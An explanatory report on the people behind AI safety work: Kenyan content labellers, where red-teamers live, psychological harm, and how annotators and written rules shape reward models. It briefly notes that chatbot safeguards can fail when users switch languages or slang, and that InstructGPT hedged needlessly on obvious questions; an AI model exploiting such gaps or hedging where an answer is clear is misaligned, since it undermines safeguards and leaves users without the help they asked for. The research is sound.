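*Time* interviewed four of the workers and read internal documents. Sama disputed much of what it found.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages in a nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful | Individual and group sessions available |
| Why the work ended | Bad publicity about Facebook moderation | Concern about images for OpenAI |

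Even on Sama's figure, a labeller started a new passage about every eight minutes. The workers' figures imply one every two to four minutes.

Most of the labellers earned a basic wage of $170 a month, plus bonuses of up to $70, according to BigDATAwire. Sama's staff in the earlier Nairobi trial, who did tasks such as tagging images, had averaged about $1.50 an hour including benefits. The figures aren't exactly comparable, but nothing in them suggests that Sama paid much extra for reading about abuse.

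OpenAI paid far more than the workers received. CBS News saw documents in which OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour per worker. Sama told *Time* that this also had to cover its buildings, supervisors and quality checks. This is the best-known case of harmful-content labelling, but it was small. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* puts the total value of the contracts at $200,000, which at $12.50 an hour would buy 16,000 hours, or eight people working full-time for a year.

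In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images, some of them illegal in the United States. According to PC Gamer's *To make an AI chat bot behave, Kenyan workers say they were "mentally scarred"*, OpenAI said it needed labelled images to make its tools safe, but had never meant Sama to collect the most extreme kind, which it blamed on a miscommunication. Images of child abuse are illegal in Kenya too, so a client could not have avoided the law by sending them there. Sama soon cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Some labellers moved to lower-paid projects and others lost their jobs.

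OpenAI defended the text labelling as a necessary step in reducing violent and sexual content, and told *Time* that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health care. MobileSyrup points out that OpenAI does not name its outsourcing partners. So outsiders can't tell whether other vendors did the same work, or where the work went after Sama stopped.

### More recent accounts from Kenya

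Software now does some of this sorting. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes how the company used its moderation tool and safety classifiers to remove harmful material from the training data. People still have to label examples to train such classifiers, and developers disclose very little about who does this work.

Workers also label disturbing material for purposes other than training content filters. In Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, described zooming in on the wounds of dead people in crime-scene photographs and outlining them. The work was meant to help a model write autopsy reports, according to the article. Kanyugi said nobody offered the labellers mental health support. He has labelled images since 2018, so some of what he describes may be several years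 old.

The association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame for an AI data company. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that he then started a second job, exchanging sexual messages with strangers while pretending to be invented people. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and lost interest in sex with his wife.

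Koebler presents the second job as the human labour behind AI sex chatbots, but Asia is less sure. In *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor*, Asia (2025) suspects that the company used his messages to train AI companions, or that customers believed he was an AI companion. The company never confirmed either, and he also wonders whether the customers came from ordinary dating sites. A business can sell conversations with invented people without using any AI, so his testimony is much better evidence about the work than about its connection to chatbots.

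The job paid $0.05 a message, so he had to send 40 messages an hour to earn $2. He could not refuse or skip a conversation. Because he had signed a confidentiality agreement, he told his wife that he was fixing servers. One of the seven colleagues he interviewed said that a partner had left and taken their two-year-old son.

### Where red-teamers live

Developers have published more about their red-teamers than about the people who label harmful content. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers, all based in the United States and most of them from Amazon Mechanical Turk. It paid them $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and they could finish at least two sets an hour, earning at least $15. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks.

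The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) acknowledges that the experts OpenAI used to red-team GPT-4 typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. OpenAI thought this had probably influenced how they interpreted risks and tested the model's politics and values.

For GPT-4o, a year later, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers who together spoke 45 languages and had "geographic backgrounds" in 29 countries. This group was probably more varied, but people's backgrounds can differ from where they live, so a chemist from Lagos who lives in London could count as Nigerian. OpenAI also didn't say how many people came from each country, so the group could have been 80 Americans and one person from each of 28 other countries.

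Google DeepMind's *STAR* (2024) used only US residents for its 1,614 hours of red-teaming, "for logistical reasons". The group was diverse by American standards: about 24 percent of the red-teamers and annotators were Black, well above the share in the US population.

More recent documents distinguish between internal and external testing. OpenAI describes internal, external and automated testing of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic refers to internal and external red-teaming of Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards. These categories show whether a tester worked for the company, but not where the tester lived. Location also matters less as software takes over more of the testing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for ways past the safeguards. But *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, also from OpenAI, describes tests that used requests from human red-teamers.

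Many developers also test their models with ready-made collections of harmful requests, so the people who write these collections influence which faults others look for. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who make or use these collections. Nine were in the United States and the rest in Singapore, South Korea, India, China, Israel, Germany and Spain, with none in Africa or Latin America. All 22 had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited people partly based on how often their work was downloaded or cited, so the sample is some evidence of who is influential in the field, though only 22 of the 76 people invited took part.

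### Singapore's multilingual tests

The largest public red-teaming exercises have often been American. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to make leading models produce unwanted output. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) compares three later exercises, two organised in the United States and one in Singapore.

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, ran its first red-teaming challenge in November and December 2024 with the American non-profit Humane Intelligence. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* describes the in-person participants as experts in culture, languages and AI from nine Asian countries, including China, South Korea, Vietnam, Indonesia, Thailand and Malaysia. The six from Japan came from universities, research centres and a professional association, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). More than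 50 people attended in person. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) gives a total of over 350 participants, including the online round.

The red-teamers tested four models, Aya, Claude, Llama and SEA-LION, for stereotypes about social groups in their own countries, in both English and regional languages. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, they first helped to identify the three most important kinds of bias in each country. IMDA recommends consulting people in each country about what counts as harmful there, because an answer that seems harmless in one country may be offensive in another.

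The second challenge had more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). It tested whether AI applications would leak private data. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, IMDA staff warn that safeguards that seem robust in English can fail when users switch languages or use local slang.

These exercises show that expert red-teaming can take place outside the West and include people from middle-income countries. But they were short public events, and testing models in Singapore for a few days does not give a Vietnamese linguist a red-teaming job in Hanoi.

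### Is the worst work sent abroad?

OpenAI's early history fits the expected pattern. From November 2021 it paid for Kenyans to read about abuse, and from August 2022 it recruited experts with Western ties to test GPT-4. Pendse and colleagues note that its later guidance on outside red-teaming recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. In Kenya, by contrast, OpenAI had left pay and mental health care to Sama. It may have learned from the criticism in between.

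Some of this work is also done in the United States. Anthropic's red-teamers were ordinary American crowdworkers doing repetitive work. According to Dawn, workers suing Scale AI in the United States say they had to talk to a chatbot about suicide, poisoning and murder. Scale AI replied that it warns workers about such topics in advance, lets them stop at any time, and provides mental health resources and a support line.

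Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) write in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that companies increasingly want to pass red-teaming to outside vendors, "often overseas". Their example is Anthropic's 2022 study, whose workers all lived in the United States. As experienced researchers on digital labour, they may well be right about the trend, but their essay gives no data on it.

Prices are another reason for caution. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, while Anthropic paid American crowdworkers at least $15, a much smaller gap than the one between the workers' own wages. The comparison understates the cost of the American option, because Sama's price included offices and supervisors, while Anthropic also had to pay the platform's fees. If OpenAI saved only a little on price, other motives may have mattered more, such as a lower risk of claims for psychological harm or Sama's supply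 of trained staff. OpenAI has not explained why it chose Kenya.

The hypothesis describes OpenAI's arrangements in 2021 and 2022 quite well, but it is wrong about routine red-teaming at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nobody outside the companies can test whether it holds for labelling today unless the companies publish the hours that people in each country spend on each job.

### Psychological harm

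Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured how red-teaming affected 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul, which many Koreans look down on. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express prejudice against people like them. Their self-rated distress rose by slightly more than one standard deviation of the individual changes, a large effect. Their opinion of how others valued their group fell, but their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. Five had reactions worrying enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support.

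The study had no control group and measured distress immediately afterwards, so it can't show lasting harm. Nobody later reported sustained distress, and 14 of the 20 participants said that 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. But Kim and colleagues had excluded seven applicants with signs of trauma, and they provided monitoring, a meditation break and a debriefing. A data worker may have none of these protections and a much longer shift.

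The evidence on people who do such work for a living comes mostly from content moderators. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators in which 93.1 percent had moderate to severe distress. The share may be so high partly because of who chose to answer, but moderators who saw disturbing material more often were also more distressed. Pendse and colleagues also draw on interviews and press accounts of guilt, nightmares and symptoms of PTSD among red-teamers. Anthropic's red-teamers, however, felt positive about their tasks.

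Pendse and colleagues think that taking part in creating harmful material may do a different kind of damage from seeing it. They cite an experiment in which people showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a virtual character they knew wasn't real. The effect was weaker, but still present, when they communicated with the character only by text. The experiment makes the idea plausible but doesn't show whether a red-teamer in California suffers more or less than a labeller in Nairobi.

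Informed consent is also weaker in some places than in others. Kim's participants knew what they would see and could leave with full pay. James Oyange, a former moderator in Nairobi, told Cockerell that he had expected a customer service job at a call centre (*In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work*, 2025).

### What a team from one culture misses

The Korean study also shows a bias that outsiders might overlook. Prejudice against regional universities can pass for a fair judgement of merit, because students supposedly earn their places by effort. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area usually wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and used this to test a chatbot. The participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful. An American team, however ethnically diverse, would probably never have thought to look for this bias.

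Kim and colleagues also cite research in which people rated the same conversation as more harmful when it stereotyped their own group. A team without members of that group might see a harmful answer and not report it. Gillespie and colleagues describe a similar problem at social media companies, which at first relied on their own employees to judge content and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities.

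A developer doesn't necessarily need to hire abroad to avoid this. A Korean who moved to California last year would also know about regional universities, though they might not keep up with new slang. But even a well-chosen team can only report what it finds, and someone at the developer still has to decide whether a sneer at a provincial university counts as a fault.

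## Do the labellers or the rule-writers decide what a model learns to prefer?

A developer can write a rule telling annotators whether a sneer at a provincial university counts as a fault, or it can leave the matter to their judgement. Either way, the reward model learns from the annotators' preference labels, which don't show whether a choice followed a rule or the annotator's own opinion.

### How disagreement becomes a score

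The reward model gives every answer a score, r. For two answers to the same request, a and b, the probability that a person prefers a is

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, and the probability rises towards 100 percent as a's lead grows. During training, the developer adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. If a fraction p of the labels favours a, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

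*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to build InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT. Annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs to learn from.

Suppose a user asks how to tell her parents that she has turned down a job they wanted her to take. Answer A advises telling them directly, and answer B suggests asking an uncle to prepare them first. In this invented example, annotators choose A 80 percent of the time in country X and 20 percent of the time in country Y.

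| Who labels | Share choosing a | Learned gap, r(a) − r(b) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% from X, 30% from Y | 62% | +0.49 |
| 30% from X, 70% from Y | 38% | −0.49 |
| Any mix, with a rule favouring a | 90% | +2.20 |

Opinions in each country stay the same across the first two rows, but the change in hiring reverses the model's preference. In the third row, the developer tells annotators to favour advice that keeps other relatives out of it, and people in both countries choose option a 90 percent of the time, so the mix of countries makes no difference.

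If 70 percent of the labels came from Y, the rule would restore a narrow majority for option a even if annotators followed it in only about a quarter of their choices (0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 38% = 51%). Changing the share of annotators hired from each country can reverse the preference only if the two countries fall on opposite sides of 50 percent. If annotators in Y chose option a 60 percent of the time, every mix would favour it.

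When the developer trains the model on these scores, a narrow majority can become a near-certainty. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and Ouyang and colleagues set the penalty's strength, β, at 0.02. In theory, complete optimisation multiplies the odds of giving a instead of b by e^(gap/β), or about 40 billion for a gap of 0.49. Real training stops far short of that but pushes in the same direction, so the model could end up rarely suggesting the uncle, even though 38 percent of the labels favoured that advice.

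### Workers who follow the client's rules

One view is that annotators mostly reproduce the client's rules, so their own values have little effect. Fieldwork by Miceli and Posada supports this view. They interviewed 55 data workers, managers and clients, did tasks on platforms operating in Venezuela, and observed three projects at an outsourcing company in Buenos Aires.

One task offered only three labels for a piece of text: sexually explicit, suggestive or non-sexual, so a worker who thought a passage was sex education could not label it that way. Managers or software checked workers' speed and accuracy, and instructions contained warnings that workers who fell short could be banned from a task or have their pay withheld. Some workers relied on Google Translate to understand the instructions, and others wrote guides in Spanish to help colleagues give the expected answers.

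Miceli and Posada conclude that poverty and dependence left workers no choice but to obey. That is a little too strong, since they also describe workers questioning instructions and helping one another. Miceli and Posada found many of their Venezuelan interviewees through online worker groups and personal referrals, so the interviewees may not be typical.

Other research reaches a similar conclusion. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation and found that workers in insecure jobs often put the client's wishes before their honest opinion to avoid losing money. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) adds that weak national institutions let foreign platforms impose whatever rules suit them. Neither is fully independent evidence, because Posada also worked on the review, and the Latin American study cites Miceli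 and Posada for its point about institutions.

If they are right, weak labour protection might reduce the influence of workers' values, because workers can lose their pay for an unusual answer. A developer that moved its labelling from California to Caracas could get labels closer to its own rules, the opposite of the usual fear about outsourcing values. Researchers could test this by giving the same comparisons to a group of annotators in one country and guaranteeing pay to only half the group.

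A developer can also influence the labels by choosing whom to hire. Ouyang and colleagues asked applicants to rank answers and flag sensitive text, and looked for roughly 75 percent agreement with their own choices, so applicants whose judgments differed greatly from theirs were unlikely to be hired. The researchers also answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

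At least one instruction to annotators seems to have affected how InstructGPT behaved. The model sometimes hedged when the answer was obvious. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about uncertain facts, but they did not test this by retraining the model with a different instruction.

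### What the instructions leave open

Even detailed instructions require judgement. For InstructGPT's final evaluations, OpenAI asked annotators to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and usually to put truth and harmlessness first. But if the stakes were low, they could prefer an answer that was "much more helpful" and "only slightly less truthful / harmless", and they had to decide what counted as "much" or "slightly".

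For borderline cases, the guidelines told labellers to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That depends on personal taste, and people in Manila and Chicago may expect different manners from an assistant. A requirement to treat others with respect also leaves room for local norms.

OpenAI, however, set the order of priorities. It told the annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness while they labelled the training data, and reversed the order only for the final evaluations. The annotators decided how to apply these priorities to particular answers.

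InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement must be carelessness, but probably not most of it. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites a study of two other preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30 percent of the examples. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were errors. That leaves genuine disagreement on more than a fifth of all examples, though much of it may concern length or tone more than moral values.

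For most comparisons, OpenAI paid only one labeller to give an opinion. The label therefore depended on who happened to receive the task, and the data did not show whether another labeller would have disagreed.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models had merely learned the habits of particular annotators. They divided the annotators into five groups, trained models on four, and tried to predict the choices of the fifth. The models were right 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the annotators they had learned from. This small drop suggests that individual quirks mattered little. But all five groups had passed the same screening and used the same instructions, and the researchers did not divide them by country, so the test can't show whether an all-Filipino team would have produced a different model.

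Anthropic gave its annotators more freedom. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators' choices only about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

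The few rules Anthropic set were not always effective. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, probably because they hadn't clicked on them. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking, so in this case the labels reflected how people worked more than what they valued.

### Who the early labellers were

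OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Scale AI and the freelance platform Upwork. Only 19 of them replied to a voluntary survey, in which 22 percent gave their nationality as Filipino, 22 percent as Bangladeshi and 17 percent as American. These percentages fit 18 answers to the nationality question: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. The 20 or so contractors who did not reply could have had quite different backgrounds.

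The survey also counted people rather than labels, so it can't show how much of the data each nationality produced. Nationality doesn't establish where someone lived, either. Chalkidis writes that 53 percent of the annotators were based in South-East Asia, but in the survey that figure refers to ethnicity. Ouyang and colleagues say only that most annotators were English speakers living in the United States or South-East Asia.

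Filipinos also worked on an earlier OpenAI project that trained models to summarise text. They made up 30 percent of the annotators who answered a survey for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), although the study describes its annotators as more likely to be White and American.

Anthropic's annotators for its 2022 assistant lived in the United States, and according to Chalkidis 68 percent of them were White. Bai and colleagues had tried workers from other countries but found in spot checks that their data was of considerably lower quality. They did not study this systematically. Anthropic therefore had a reason to keep this work in a high-wage country, regardless of the law elsewhere.

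Even in a large workforce, a few people can produce most of the data. At one stage, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80 percent of Anthropic's. Bai and colleagues chose which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, which probably favoured educated people who write English fluently. Among Anthropic's red-teamers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 66 percent had at least a college degree, twice the share in the American population.

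Customers also had some influence, because their requests determined what the annotators judged. Most of the requests behind InstructGPT's preference labels came from people using OpenAI's models. More than 96 percent of the whole dataset was in English. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted users from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the group towards their own networks.

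All these figures describe models that are several years old. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) argues that feedback has since become more diverse because people in 193 countries can rate OpenAI's answers. But the number of countries doesn't show how many people rate answers or how much their ratings affect training.

### Developers stopped describing their annotators

More recent information is scarce. For his 2025 audit, Chalkidis read the public documents for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He asked ten questions about each, including who chose the model's goals, what happened when goals conflicted, how the company selected annotators, and whether it published their labels. He graded the information from 0 (none) to 4 (complete).

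The companies were fairly open about their goals. For all six model families, they aimed for some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, which Anthropic researchers had proposed in 2021. For half the families, however, they did not state in the documents who had chosen these goals. Chalkidis infers that the development teams chose them on behalf of their employers.

OpenAI and Anthropic described their annotators' backgrounds in 2022 but not for later models. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 described testing annotators on reading, writing and agreement with its guidelines on sensitive topics, but gave no demographic information. The documents for Gemma and Qwen contained nothing about hiring annotators. Xu and colleagues say in summarising the audit that after 2022 major models "virtually stopped reporting on annotator backgrounds or training practices". This is fair for backgrounds,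 but Llama 2 is an exception for training and selection. NVIDIA's preference dataset, which the audit did not examine, shows that a company can still publish its annotators' countries.

Chalkidis suggests several explanations for the decline, including commercial secrecy, a new focus on reasoning and greater use of AI feedback. The audit covers only public documents up to August 2025, so a missing answer could mean that a company used few human labels or chose not to describe them. In the earlier example, outsiders do not know how many annotators come from X and Y or how strictly the company enforces its rules.

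Preference datasets have also grown. InstructGPT's covered about 33,000 training requests, while Meta collected around 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. The nationalities of 18 people in 2022 are therefore a poor guide to who labels data for today's models.

### AI feedback moves the decision to the authors

With AI feedback, a model chooses between two answers using one of the developer's written principles. The developer can then train a reward model on these choices, just as with human ones, but no longer has a mix of annotators from X and Y. If the model chooses answer a 90 percent of the time, the reward gap is again about 2.2. An author who rewrites the principle can change millions of future labels without hiring or retraining anyone.

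Anthropic introduced this method in late 2022 and called its set of principles a constitution. At first, a model judged which answers were less harmful, while people still judged which were more helpful. Chalkidis quotes Anthropic as saying that the constitution gives a model "explicit values", whereas human feedback determines them implicitly. Some of the principles came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and others were instructions to consider non-Western perspectives.

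A written constitution has advantages over a set of labels. Anyone can read a principle and object to it, and the rule-writers can include views that their annotators don't hold. But the rule-writers also choose which views to include, and if a principle mentions a non-Western perspective, the model has to interpret what that means. Its interpretation depends on the text it learned from and on any earlier human feedback. Past annotators could therefore still influence the model's labels after a company has stopped hiring them.

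The main developers now combine written rules with human and AI judgements, though they describe their methods in very different detail.

| Developer | Written rules | How the rules enter training |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Constitution, rewritten in January 2026 | Claude uses it to write and rank answers, and people also compare answers |
| OpenAI | Model Spec, first published in 2024 | Human trainers use it as guidance, and reasoning models learn safety rules from the text |
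| Google | Safety policies and grading rubrics | Gemini 2.5 learned from human preferences and from a model applying the rubrics |
| Meta | Guidelines for annotators | Llama 4 used human data from vendors and model-generated data |
| Alibaba | Six labelling criteria for Qwen 2.5 | Annotators ranked answers for Qwen 2, and later models used more model-generated data |

People are still part of the process, but Munir and colleagues describe a shift from producing labels to checking a model's labels. A checker is more likely to accept a plausible suggestion than to do the extra work of rejecting it. An annotator in Nairobi who would have chosen option b might therefore approve option a if the model has already selected it. The annotator's opinion then has less effect, though the company can still say that a human reviewed the label.

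The rule-writers are therefore gaining influence over anything a developer writes rules for. Annotators keep most of their influence where the rules are vague, or where a developer asks for their taste or expertise. A company that moves labelling from Manila to Nairobi would change little where written rules settle the answer, but it could change more where annotators rely on their own judgement, if people in the two cities disagree.

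Some developers have asked the public to help with the rules. Anthropic worked with researchers who trained a model on a constitution that about 1,000 American adults helped write. Chalkidis thinks this experiment is the most likely origin of a disability rights principle that Anthropic added for Claude 3. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people from different countries about its Model Spec and adopted some of their preferences. Both groups were much larger than InstructGPT's team of annotators, but the companies decided which questions to ask and which suggestions to accept.

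## Does the annotators' country show up in the finished model?

A Kenyan annotator's values can reach a finished model only if Kenyans judge answers differently from people elsewhere, training on their labels changes how a model behaves, and that change survives everything else that goes into the model. Researchers have tested each of these conditions separately, but no public study seems to follow one country's labels all the way into a commercial model.

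### Do people in different countries prefer different answers?

The largest comparison comes from Meta. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), the polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as a request for help with writer's block or a question about the Normans, and chose the answer they liked best from four options for each.

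Most of the answers varied along two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and individual freedom. A secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5, and one at the opposite end 0. Each person's score was the average across their answers.

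People within each country differed widely. Most scored near the balanced middle, but a substantial share fell in each of the four corners. The five countries' distributions looked much alike, and Zhang and colleagues found that the two dimensions did not explain variation between countries.

This is surprising, because countries differ widely on these dimensions in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the requests were too ordinary. The survey asks about God, abortion and national pride, and a person's views on those may not affect which travel tips they like. The result probably holds for much of what people ask chatbots, but it is weak evidence about the sensitive questions where a developer would worry most about values. All the answers also came from one Llama model, so they may have left out what some Brazilians or Indians would have wanted.

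Countries seem to differ more in what people find offensive. Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues asked more than 4,000 people in 21 countries to rate online comments, and found substantial regional differences. Moral concerns, particularly about care and purity, helped explain these differences. But individuals also disagreed a great deal. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Ghost Annotator* that each comment in this dataset had about 32 ratings, which on average covered 92 percent of the points on the scale, so a typical comment struck some people as harmless and others as extremely offensive.

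Differences between groups within a country can also be large. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers to requests about gender. Men rated the answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale. The model also included country, but the published table of significant effects doesn't list it. Germany and the United States are both rich Western countries, so this is a weak test of whether country matters.

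People in the same group only partly agreed about what was toxic. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Every group they examined scored between 0.33 and 0.44, whether they grouped people by gender, politics or ethnicity.

PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people's ratings of chatbot answers, covers more countries but is harder to interpret. Its participants wrote their own requests, and only one person judged the answers to each. If Mexicans and Canadians gave different ratings, they may have asked about different things. Meta's newer Community Alignment dataset partly solves this problem. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries as the survey. For 2,582 of the requests, at least ten people judged the answers. Zhang and colleagues report paying these annotators $28 to $90 an hour,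 depending on education and country. Even the lowest rate is almost 19 times what Sama paid in the Nairobi trial, so these annotators may not judge answers as lower-paid workers would.

### People who disagree with themselves

Some apparent differences in values may be noise. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 percent of these pairs. In PluriHarms, a dataset of 100 people's ratings of how harmful requests are, the figure was 36 percent, although the paired requests were less alike. One PRISM participant gave the same friendly greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. One PluriHarms participant gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's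 safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

These errors don't cancel out, because the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of requests. Removing people at random would also have flipped some close verdicts, so inconsistency may not account for all of these changes. The result also doesn't show which verdicts were right, or whether a reward model trained on the filtered labels would be better.

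The size of the effect matters for comparisons between countries. If a vendor in one country pays by the item and its annotators rush, while a vendor in another pays by the hour, the first group might look more tolerant of harmful requests even if both groups have the same values. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, which gives little reason to think that workers from some countries are naturally careless.

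### Training a model on one group's labels

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM to test what happens when a reward model learns from a single country. The researchers first measured how often an existing reward model picked the answer preferred by people in each of seven countries, where guessing would be right half the time. They then trained a separate copy on each country's labels and tested it on other people from the same country.

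| | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6 | 60.9 | +9.3 |
| New Zealand | 56.6 | 62.6 | +6.0 |
| Chile | 54.5 | 60.0 | +5.5 |
| Canada | 60.4 | 63.6 | +3.2 |
| Israel | 63.0 | 66.0 | +2.9 |
| Australia | 59.6 | 59.9 | +0.3 |
| South Africa | 64.1 | 61.8 | −2.3 |
| Average | 58.6 | 62.1 | +3.6 |

Local labels helped on average, but the original reward model's accuracy did not divide neatly between Western countries and the rest. It predicted South Africans' choices better than any other country's, and did worse for New Zealanders than for Israelis. The samples were also small. Oh and colleagues left out several countries because too few people there had taken part.

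Part of the gain may have nothing to do with nationality. A copy of the model trained on Mexican labels also learns what PRISM's conversations look like and how its participants score answers, and it might have learned this equally well from Chilean labels. Training on one country's labels and testing on another's would help check this, but the main results don't include such a test.

Another experiment by Oh and colleagues suggests that people in these countries share many preferences. They trained copies only on the comparisons where a country's annotators had disagreed with the original reward model. On average, these copies predicted the country's choices correctly just 46.9 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The disagreements alone were a poor guide to what people there wanted, and some were probably errors.

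Ali and colleagues trained seven fairly small language models directly on ratings from particular groups, though they did not split the ratings by country. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' changed the models' scores for emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points, and training on White instead of Black participants' ratings changed them by 4.7 points. Using women's ratings instead of men's changed toxicity scores by 3.4 points. These effects are real but modest, and technical decisions had larger ones. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than using only the majority's verdict. A developer who hires a balanced group of annotators could therefore lose much of the benefit by reducing their ratings to a majority verdict.

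Ratings may depend more on the individual annotator than on the annotator's demographic group. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people to predict how each person would rate a text. Giving the model an annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little, but giving it an ID number for the annotator improved them much more. The demographic details were almost useless for predicting the ratings of people who were not in the training data. They had helped mainly when an annotator's combination of details was rare enough to identify that person.

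The study did not include nationality, which might be more informative than age or education. But if nationality works the same way as they do, a model's values would depend more on which Kenyans a vendor hires than on whether it hires in Kenya. The choice of individuals would matter most when a few people do most of the work, as they did for Anthropic's early data.

### Annotators can choose only from what they see

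A preference label can't teach a model to give an answer that the annotator was never shown. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. An annotator in Lagos might prefer an answer that mentions faith, but if all the answers shown are secular, the label will only record which of those the annotator preferred.

Zhang and colleagues found that this happens often. They asked 21 models to write sets of four answers to everyday requests, much as a developer would when preparing a labelling task. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, none of the four answers expressed traditional values, or none expressed survival values.

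They then tested whether labels could overcome this. They replaced the human annotators with another model, GPT-4o, and told it to always choose the answer that best expressed a given value, such as traditionalism. When it chose from ordinary candidate answers, the trained models barely changed, and their answers beat the original model's only slightly more often than chance. When the researchers had the candidates written to represent different values, the trained models won about 70 to 90 percent of the time.

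GPT-4o labelled the data far more consistently than any person would, but it still didn't change the models' values when it chose from ordinary answers. A company could therefore hire thousands of religious annotators in Nigeria and end up with a secular chatbot. GPT-4o also judged the results, so its mistakes could have affected the exact figures, but they would not easily explain such a large gap.

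### Did African workers teach ChatGPT to say "delve"?

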